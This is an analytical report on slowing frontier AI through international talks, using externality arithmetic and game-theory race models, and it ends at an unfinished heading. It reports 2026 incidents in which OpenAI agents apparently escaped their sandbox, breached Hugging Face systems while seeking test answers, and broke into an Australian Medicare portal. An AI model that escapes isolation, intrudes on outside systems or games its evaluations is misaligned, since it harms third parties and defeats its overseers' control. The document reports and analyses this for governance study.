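# Pacing AI Development by International Consultation, and States' Fear of Falling Behind

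## Why AI is built nationally but affects everyone

Pacing AI development means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier AI advance, without stopping the work. Frontier AI covers the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few firms do nearly all of that work, most of them in the United States and China, but their systems and the associated risks reach every country with an internet connection. A government that worries about the speed of development has no authority over firms abroad, and if it slows its own firms, it may give a rival a permanent lead. Talks between governments have therefore drawn interest as a way for all of them to slow down together.

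### Who builds frontier AI, and how states push it along

The United States spends more on AI than China, and the two together spend more than the rest of the world, according to the London policy institute Chatham House. It puts reported private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected Chinese AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion, a rise of 48 per cent. The American figure leaves out public money, so the true gap is probably wider. Companies such as Google and OpenAI build the models. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft run many of the data centres.

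Governments rarely decide what these firms train or when. Outside what it calls China's state-directed labs, Chatham House finds that the most consequential decisions happen inside private companies. Even the Chinese exception needs a qualification, since DeepSeek and Alibaba are private companies too, though they work under closer state guidance than their American rivals. What both states do is make the work cheaper, faster and safer from foreign competition:

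- **Subsidy for chips.** The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support chip factories on American soil. China's national semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan for its third phase in 2024.
- **Export policy.** Since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them, though it has changed the terms several times. With allies it has formed Pax Silica, a coalition for securing the supply chain.
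- **Energy.** The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 promised faster permits for data centres and for the power supply they need.
- **Procurement.** In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The same plan aims to shield the industry from hard regulation, and President Trump has tried to stop individual American states from regulating AI. A government that can speed up permits, chip supplies and contracts can also hold them back, so the two leading countries can influence the pace of AI development even where they have no law about it.

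### Two incidents from 2026

Hugging Face is an American company whose platform developers around the world use to share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, carrying out long chains of actions on computers by themselves, and OpenAI meant them to work cut off from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they got around that isolation and entered Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had instructed them to do. They were looking for answers to their test questions, and they obtained a limited amount of private data.

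Hugging Face suffered a breach that OpenAI had the information to prevent. Hugging Face caught the intrusion, went to the police and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who the attacker was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, which adds that the incident is likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, said he saw no malicious intent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's technical account, reports that the company had missed several earlier warnings. One of its teams had noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how much the agents were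 communicating with one another, and testing resumed.

Both companies are American, so this is mainly a case of harm spreading beyond one firm, whereas the Medicare incident crossed a border. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) draws this timeline from government documents that a minister tabled in parliament.

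The same documents show how long it took the Australian government to learn of the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, in a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. The agency's staff read the message almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Australia had no notice of the breach for nearly twelve weeks after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained of the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also asked why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intruder.

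The damage was small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor". He also described the agent's dealings with the health institute and two other public bodies as entirely normal, which is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt that the later documents describe. The incident matters mainly because Australia had so little say in it. An American company chose the model, the task, the safeguards and when to tell anyone. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion.

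### The externality, with numbers

Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others who had no say in it. The usual example is factory smoke that drifts over a neighbouring town. The factory's owner considers all of the profit but only the harm the smoke does to him, so he runs the factory more than he would if he lived in the town.

A state deciding how fast its AI firms should go is in a similar position. Suppose that going faster is worth 10 to the state, in whatever unit it uses for its own welfare, and adds 40 of expected harm worldwide. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a disaster that does 4,000 of harm counts as 40. Going faster leaves the world as a whole worse off by 30. But if the state bears 15% of the harm, its share is 6, so it comes out 4 ahead while everyone else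 bears the other 34.

In general, a state that considers only its own interests goes faster whenever its gain, *b*, is greater than *s* × *H*, where *H* is the worldwide harm and *s* is the state's share of it. This means it goes faster whenever *s* is below *b* / *H*, which here is 10 / 40, or 25%.

| State's share of the harm | Harm it bears | Its net result | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.6 | +8.4 | goes faster |
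| 15% | 6 | +4 | goes faster |
| 25% | 10 | 0 | indifferent |
| 40% | 16 | −6 | holds back |

The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output, which gives a rough guide to its share of the harm. If AI harms people roughly evenly across the world, the American share is near the figure in the top row. If the harm is concentrated where money and computer networks are, the share is close to the tipping point, so a slightly worse forecast would change the decision.

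The example leaves out benefits to other countries, which are also externalities. New medicines and cheaper software help countries that had no part in building the AI behind them. If going faster also brought 35 of benefit to the rest of the world, the total would be 10 + 35 − 40, a gain of 5, and a state that held back would leave the world as a whole worse off. The case for slowing down therefore depends on estimating that harms to outsiders exceed benefits to outsiders by more than the racing state itself gains. The incidents of 2026 show that outsiders are harmed and that the firms responsible may be late to notice, but they do not settle whether the harm is that large.

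### Harms that countries divide and harms that each suffers in full

The arithmetic so far treats harm as a total divided among countries. This fits many cases reasonably well, such as data breaches, fraud, and the cost of cleaning up after an agent that strayed from its task. If one country suffers 15% of the world's AI-assisted fraud, other countries suffer the remaining 85%.

The harm from loss of control is not divided among states in this way. Loss of control means AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them, on a scale those people can no longer correct. In the worst case researchers fear, the state that built the system would lose everything, and its loss would be no smaller because other states lost everything too. If going faster adds a 1% chance of such an event, and the state values what it would lose at 2,000, its own expected loss is 20, twice its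 gain. Even a perfectly selfish government would hold back, at least if no rival would run the same risk in its place.

Two governments that care equally about foreigners can still disagree about whether to slow down, because they estimate the risk differently. With the same gain of 10 and possible loss of 2,000, the break-even probability is 0.5%, so a government that believes the added risk is 1% slows down and one that believes it is 0.1% continues. Better evidence about the danger could persuade the second government to slow down, but an appeal to its generosity would not.

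Self-interest still does not make the racing state careful enough. If the rest of the world would lose another 18,000 in the same event, the total loss is 20,000 and the break-even probability for everyone together is 0.05%. The externality therefore returns over a narrower range of probabilities, between 0.05% and 0.5%, where the gamble is worthwhile for the racing state but not for the world as a whole.

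Washington and Beijing appear to accept some of this reasoning. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and VOA notes that both face the possibility of an autonomous system triggering a cyberattack or a crisis neither intended. But both governments also see AI as a strategic prize. Chatham House describes the goal of the competition as an advantage that no rival could match, and a state that believes such an advantage is possible will value its gain from going faster at far more than 10.

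### Countries with no frontier developer

In this arithmetic, most countries are only among those who bear the remaining 34. Albanese described their situation in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. He argued that no government could "press pause" on AI, and that trying to would cut Australia off from the opportunities while leaving it open to "risks created elsewhere". The agent had entered the Medicare portal 26 days before the speech, but nobody in Canberra knew.

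His government chose to take part. Australia has land, sunlight and a stable legal system, and AI companies need sites and power for their data centres, so Australia can set conditions on what they build there. Other countries without a leading developer also have something developers need. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But governments can more easily use this bargaining power to win investment, jobs and access than to slow research in California or Hangzhou, and a government that uses it to demand restraint risks losing the access it was bargaining for. Chatham House finds that many countries in the Global South put access to AI infrastructure and computing power ahead of making their own rules, and that anxiety about access has made middle powers less keen on strict governance.

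The two aims conflicted in Australia in September 2026. Marles travelled to California early that month to discuss collaboration with Altman and other technology executives, some weeks after OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) quotes Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, as saying the country had no federal oversight of AI models. In November Albanese announced a regulator with powers to impose penalties, and a duty on AI companies to report breaches and misaligned behaviour. Parliament is due to receive the bill in 2027. A reporting duty would shorten the twelve weeks, but it would not give Australia a say in what OpenAI trains next.

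Expertise is scarce. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major private labs spend in a week. A country with a smaller budget has to rely largely on what the developers choose to tell it.

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders, speaking for 20 countries and the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and an international institution that could bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. It repeats scientists' and executives' warnings about the pace of development but does not ask for it to slow, and it insists that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. That caution makes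 sense for countries that want the spillover benefits and fear the spillover harms. The United States and China did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, and the statement is not binding. *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, on the Greek site Reporter.gr, relays the Wall Street Journal and adds that the governments pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly govern consumers of AI, while the leading firms are based elsewhere.

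### What slowing down could mean

People who talk about slowing AI often mean different things by it, and the differences affect what a government would be agreeing to.

*Pacing* means continuing development at a limited speed. A *pause* is a temporary stop to some defined part of it. OpenAI did something close to this when it delayed its own frontier training runs after the Hugging Face breach, and it has since written of "pacing capabilities when needed". A *moratorium* is an agreed ban on a defined kind of development that lasts until stated conditions are met. In everyday usage the term is looser. The one-year stop on new data centres in New York, which ADM+S Centre mentions in its commentary on Albanese's speech, is also called a moratorium, although one government imposed it alone and it ends on a set date.

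In a *consultation*, governments exchange information and views without committing to a result. They can therefore consult for years without needing *verification*, which means checking, by technical or human means, that a party is keeping a commitment.

Pacing AI development is also different from the "pacing problem", an older phrase for technology's tendency to move faster than the rules that govern it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for communications technology, uses the phrase in that sense. Faster lawmaking would ease the pacing problem without slowing AI development.

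A limit on speed must also specify what it applies to, and there are at least four options. The most familiar is *release*, where a developer finishes a model and waits, or opens it to a few users first. This protects the public from the product, but the agents in both incidents of 2026 were internal. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule about release would not have applied to it.

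A limit on *training runs* acts earlier. It could cap the computation used in any single run, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations), or require an interval and a safety review between large runs. But better methods get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed cap slows progress less each year.

*Compute growth* is the broadest thing governments could limit. They could restrict how many advanced chips enter service, or how quickly new data centres open. Buildings, power lines and chip shipments are comparatively easy to see, but the same chips serve hospitals, banks and ordinary office software, so the limits would affect them too.

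The last candidate is *automated AI research*, the use of AI systems to design and test their successors. A limit here might require human approval at set steps, or cap the computing power available to AI systems working on AI. It addresses the worry that AI development will accelerate until no one can supervise it. But a foreign government would have great difficulty telling a data centre where agents are improving the next model from one where they are writing accounting software, because the two look much the same from outside.

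## When racing is rational: three games and the models built on them

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on what a limit on AI development would cover, and each must now decide whether to keep to it. A state that slows down gains little safety if its rival doesn't, and it may also lose its lead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can model this decision. Each state chooses to pace or to race without seeing the other's choice, and a number called a payoff measures how good each of the four possible results is for that state.

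### The prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and chicken

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, a state that races while its rival paces takes the lead and gets a payoff of 4, while the rival falls behind and gets 0. If both pace, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since it yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival paces and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

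Cutting the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 produces an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt. If the rival paces, pacing now pays 3 and racing only 2. If the rival races, racing still pays more. The best choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability that the rival paces. Pacing pays 3 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, which averages 3*p*. Racing pays 2 with probability *p* and 1 with probability 1 − *p*. Pacing is better when

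3*p* > 2*p* + 1 − *p*

which simplifies to *p* > 1/2. A state should pace if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The figure of one half comes from these particular payoffs, and a government with more to fear from falling behind would need more confidence. Two results are stable, in the sense that neither state gains by changing course alone: both pace, or both race. Game theorists call such a result a Nash equilibrium.

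*Chicken* takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. It has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma with the lowest two swapped, so mutual racing yields 0 and falling behind yields 1.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| This state races, the rival paces | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both pace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
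| Both race | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| This state paces, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In chicken, each state wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Pacing is better only when *p* is below one half, so a state that expects its rival to race will pace. If Washington can convince Beijing that it will race no matter what, Beijing's best reply is to pace, and Washington gets 4. A government might make such a threat believable by spending money it cannot get back, or by passing a law that forbids any slowdown. But Beijing has the same incentive, and if both commit to racing, both get 0.

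How much diplomacy can achieve differs greatly among the three games. In a prisoner's dilemma, Washington does better by racing even if it believes Beijing's promise to pace, so promises alone are not enough. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating or the prospect that cheating today will end cooperation tomorrow. In an assurance game, talk can be enough, because a government that is confident of its rival's restraint has no reason to race.

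Even in an assurance game, a promise is weak evidence. A state that secretly intends to race gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival paces, so it too has a motive to promise restraint. Talks therefore have to give each government some reason to believe the other. In chicken, talks may do harm because they give both sides an occasion to announce that they will never slow down.

### What governments believe about the danger and the prize

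A government's beliefs about AI largely determine which game it is in. Adding danger to the prisoner's dilemma shows how. Suppose that if at least one state races, each state expects harm of *L*, for instance from an AI system that nobody can control, and that if both race, each expects further harm of *M*, because more systems could go wrong and both sides take less care.

If the rival paces, the state's payoff is 4 − *L* from racing and 3 from pacing, so it races only when *L* is below 1. If the rival races, the state suffers *L* whatever it does. Its payoff is then 1 − *L* − *M* from racing and −*L* from pacing, so it races only when *M* is below 1.

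| | Second racer adds little danger (*M* < 1) | Second racer adds much danger (*M* > 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **One racer causes little danger (*L* < 1)** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **One racer causes much danger (*L* > 1)** | Assurance game | Each state paces whatever the rival does |

The size of the prize sets the threshold that *L* has to exceed. Here the threshold is 1, the difference between winning alone and pacing together. A government that thinks sole leadership in AI is worth 10 more than shared restraint will race until *L* passes 10. *L* and *M* count only the harm that the state itself would bear, not the harm to others, and this externality makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

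This explains why scholars who agree on the mathematics disagree about AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025; discussed in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026) that the race itself is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In the terms used here, they think *L* is large, because they expect racing to raise the risks of a war between great powers and of losing control of AI so much that no rational state would want to race alone.

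Talks can help even in a prisoner's dilemma if governments exchange evidence about danger as well as promises. Once a government believes that its own racing would seriously endanger its country, it is in an assurance game, and promises start to matter.

### Self-interest as a route to a moratorium

People who object to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a moratorium in October 2025. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a ban in one country would give China an enormous advantage, and cited Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's plans to spend more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues built a model to find out when this objection fails.

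The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. A state that wins the race safely gets 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so when *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states lose *C*. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state slower and so less likely to win. The model also includes uncertainty, *σ*, about what it takes to build superintelligence. When *σ* is small, a small advantage in capability or speed is nearly always enough to win.

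A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (*e*^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *B* = 0.15 / *σ* measures the boost from racing. For evenly matched states *q* is one half. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the two thresholds come to about 1.6 and 8.9. If loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. In between lies an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust".

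A smaller prize makes a pause easier. With *W* = 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, to about 0.8 and 2.2 when *W* is 1 and *σ* is doubled to 0.2.

A different problem appears when one state is clearly ahead, say with an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 again, if *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The leader's chance of winning drops to 62%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". The leader cannot fix it with reassurances, because the laggard already knows that the leader will pause.

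The model shows that a moratorium can serve a selfish state's interests, but it is weaker support for an actual ban. In the formulas, two states that "pause" still compete, and one still wins, but safely. This describes slower, more careful development, which is closer to pacing than to a moratorium. The model also leaves out secret cheating and assumes that the two states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

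Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and so are moving towards the range where a pause makes sense. Their evidence is open letters, polls, the British AI safety summit of 2023, the founding of safety institutes and an order by President Biden that made developers share safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The polls are of Americans, but the argument also requires China's government to change its mind. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

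### How competitors trade safety for speed

A government usually has more than two choices, since it can race with more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on this problem extends or corrects. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Teams gain little by skimping on safety when *μ* is large, because capability decides the race, but when *μ* is small the team with the lowest safety level tends to win.

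Another quantity, enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. It ranges from 0, where the team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three levels of knowledge. Putting enmity 1 and *μ* = 2 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
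|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. A team that cuts its precautions faces the extra risk only if it wins. With five teams, each wins less often, but cutting precautions still moves a team ahead of the others. In the exceptional case, the teams that cut precautions are the weak ones, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

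Reducing enmity always lowers the risk in this model. If two teams know everything about each other, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk at *μ* = 2 from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and trust between nations.

The model's most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When every team's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind abandons its precautions to stay ahead. This is unwelcome news for diplomats, because one of the first things governments might do in talks is tell each other about their progress.

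### Whether disclosure makes a race safer

The result depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the highest score always wins, which means even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Real research seldom works this way. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which better performance only makes a state more likely to win. A number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much more likely. At *m* = 6, a state with an advantage of 0.1, on a scale where dropping all precautions is worth 1, wins about 65% of the time.

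Public information then has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners would not change the result, while states that discover they are close cut corners more. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, disclosure makes the race more dangerous when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Openness helps if progress in AI depends on luck and wide searching, but it hurts between close rivals if each extra chip and each skipped test brings a predictable gain.

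They illustrate this with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By the time Washington learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Better information could have prevented some of this buildup. But accurate information sped up the race to launch satellites. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, also in October 1957, it proved that it was slightly ahead, and the United States rushed to put up a satellite of its own within four months.

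These cases illustrate the mechanism but hardly test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information, and some fit loosely. For example, South Africa's secret nuclear programme represents a close race with private information, though it is unclear which capable leader South Africa was close behind.

It is also uncertain whether a state that finds itself far behind relaxes. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that a laggard holds back from using a risky technology before it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that lagging participants in a laboratory tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option, and that participants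 in general responded to what their opponent had just done. An experiment with individuals is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that news of a gap could make the weaker side more reckless.

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each competitor sets its level of safety only once. It may know where its rivals stand, but it cannot respond step by step to what they do. A government that has agreed to pace needs a different kind of information, about what its rival is doing now. Studying that requires a model in which the players can react to each other.

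### When competitors can watch each other and respond

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing the development of frontier AI, and the leaders of other American AI firms soon expressed support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would pace development without a government making them. They model two firms, not two states, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

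Each firm sets its speed of development anywhere from 0 to 1 and can change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. No disaster can happen while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Before a disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

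To pace, in this model, means that both firms advance exactly as fast as safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh compare the danger of racing, expressed as a rate of disaster per unit of time, with two cutoffs:

- **Lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).** This is how much faster each firm's profits grow when both race than when both pace. If the danger is lower than this, the firms do not pace permanently.
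- **Upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*.** This is how much growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the danger is higher than this, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so racing regardless of circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable, as in an assurance game. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

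Below the lower cutoff, each firm makes more money when both race than when both pace, so the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma and have no reason to agree to pace. The public might still want them to slow down, but the firms in the model don't account for harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted some of that harm. Governments might too, because they risk losing citizens as well as revenue.

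Two other results concern timing. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because safe development then sacrifices less growth. Pacing is hardest to start late, because a firm whose systems have already gone far beyond what safety measures can handle would remain in danger during a long wait for safety to catch up. Such a firm may prefer to keep racing.

So far each firm sees immediately what the other is doing, so one that breaks away gains no lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm can now build up a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L* in secret, so it can again gain by racing alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Between the cutoffs, the firms can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant rate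 of disaster outside the safe range, the longest delay they can tolerate is about 0.2 units of time if the disaster rate is 0.7, and about 0.6 if it is 0.9, because greater danger makes cheating less attractive.

The model therefore supports disclosure of what firms have built internally, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies. For example, rivals could not have learned of the unreleased AI model behind the Hugging Face breach by studying OpenAI's products.

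This conclusion is compatible with that of Armstrong and colleagues because the two answer different questions. News that a rival is close behind can provoke a sprint between states that have no agreement, while news that a rival is still keeping to an agreed speed removes a reason to sprint. But one report can contain both kinds of news. An inspector who confirms that a Chinese laboratory is pacing may also reveal that it is only three months behind.

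According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing also tends to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Governments that want to know how fast their rivals are moving would probably have to bargain for that information.

### How much of the danger comes from competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much faster competing firms develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model follows three AI laboratories in one country from the point when AI systems can automate machine learning engineering until they surpass human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among research to make AI more capable, research to make it safer, and services for customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future business of all three. If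 there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning.

Gan asks how much safety a laboratory would demand in return for one more month of delay. Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, nobody loses a place in the race. The only cost of waiting is that profits come later, which he sets at *r* = 0.25% a month. A racing laboratory demands much more:

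*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *κ* measures how strongly the prize favours whoever arrives first, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry is worth at the end. The first term is three times the discount rate because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. With *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the total is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A month's delay has to remove 33 times as much danger to persuade a racing laboratory as to justify a delay for everyone.

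| Arrangement | Compute for safety | Modelled risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 5% | 75.0% |
| They race, but must spend more on safety | 25% | 53.6% |
| A common pace, with at most 12 months' delay | 5% | 47% |
| A common pace, with no limit on delay | 5% | 5.8% |
| A common pace, with no limit on delay | 25% | 4.1% |

Racing laboratories offset some of the benefit of more safety research by going faster. When Gan makes all three spend 25% of their compute on safety, they put the remaining 75% into capability research, up from 50%, and leave nothing for customers. The common pace achieves far more, but with 5% of compute spent on safety, it is close to a standstill. The laboratories spend 0.06% of their compute on capability research and take 69 months to make progress that would otherwise take 18. If governments could tolerate only a year's delay, most of the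 benefit would disappear.

The figures come from a model and are not forecasts. The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, and he set the danger in his model to match. He also chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. He describes the numbers as illustrative and repeats the calculation with a starting risk of 25%, which a common pace lowers to 3.8%. Competition still raises the danger in that version, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The thresholds of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh also depend on assumed values. They help to show which beliefs matter, but a government cannot use them to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

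In Gan's model, as in the older one, the risk rises with the number of competitors, from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If only one of three laboratories adopts the common pace, its rivals slow down a little and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction that the rule would bring if it bound all three.

Gan's model suggests one way to slow a race without setting a speed limit. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry and all would slow to the common pace. This demands much more disclosure than reporting how capable one's systems are, and Gan concedes that in practice laboratories publish late and leave things out.

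It would also reach foreign rivals, which his model omits. All three of his laboratories are in one country, whose government could in principle make them share their findings or follow a common limit. A competitor in another country could read the findings and ignore the limit.

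## How far one country can slow down alone

If the United States made its own laboratories slow down while China's carried on, China would still need time to catch up. A *lead* is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. A country that is six months ahead can use up some of its lead by going slower and still remain first. How long it can do this depends on how much it slows down and on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader's work.

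### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and drops to half speed, while China continues at full speed. Each month, the United States makes half a month of full-speed progress and China makes a whole month, so the gap shrinks by half a month and China catches up after 12 months.

This assumes that China learns nothing from American work. In fact Chinese companies learn a good deal from it, so a slower America would slow them too. Let *f* be the leader's speed as a fraction of full speed, and *d* the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader's. The independent part of the follower's work continues at full speed and the dependent part slows with the leader, which gives the follower a speed of (1 − *d*) + *d* × *f*. Subtracting the leader's speed, *f*, leaves (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) as the rate at which the gap closes. Therefore

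months until the follower catches up = lead / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *f*))

If half of China's progress depends on American progress, China takes 6 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 24 months to catch up under the same slowdown.

| With a six-month lead | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader stops completely | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Leader goes at half speed | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
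| Leader goes at 80% of full speed | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| Progress the leader can forgo in total | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The bottom row is the same for every speed. A leader at half speed forgoes six months of progress in a year, and a leader at 80% speed takes 30 months to forgo the same amount. In general, a leader can forgo lead / (1 − *d*) of progress, which is also the longest it can delay any dangerous capability before the follower develops it first. Going slower uses up this delay sooner but doesn't lengthen it. A government that wants to keep half its lead in reserve has to halve every figure in the table.

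The table probably makes the leader's position look better than it is. It treats *d* as fixed, although a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. It also treats the follower's full speed as constant, although a follower could move much faster once its AI systems do most of its research.

### How far ahead the United States is

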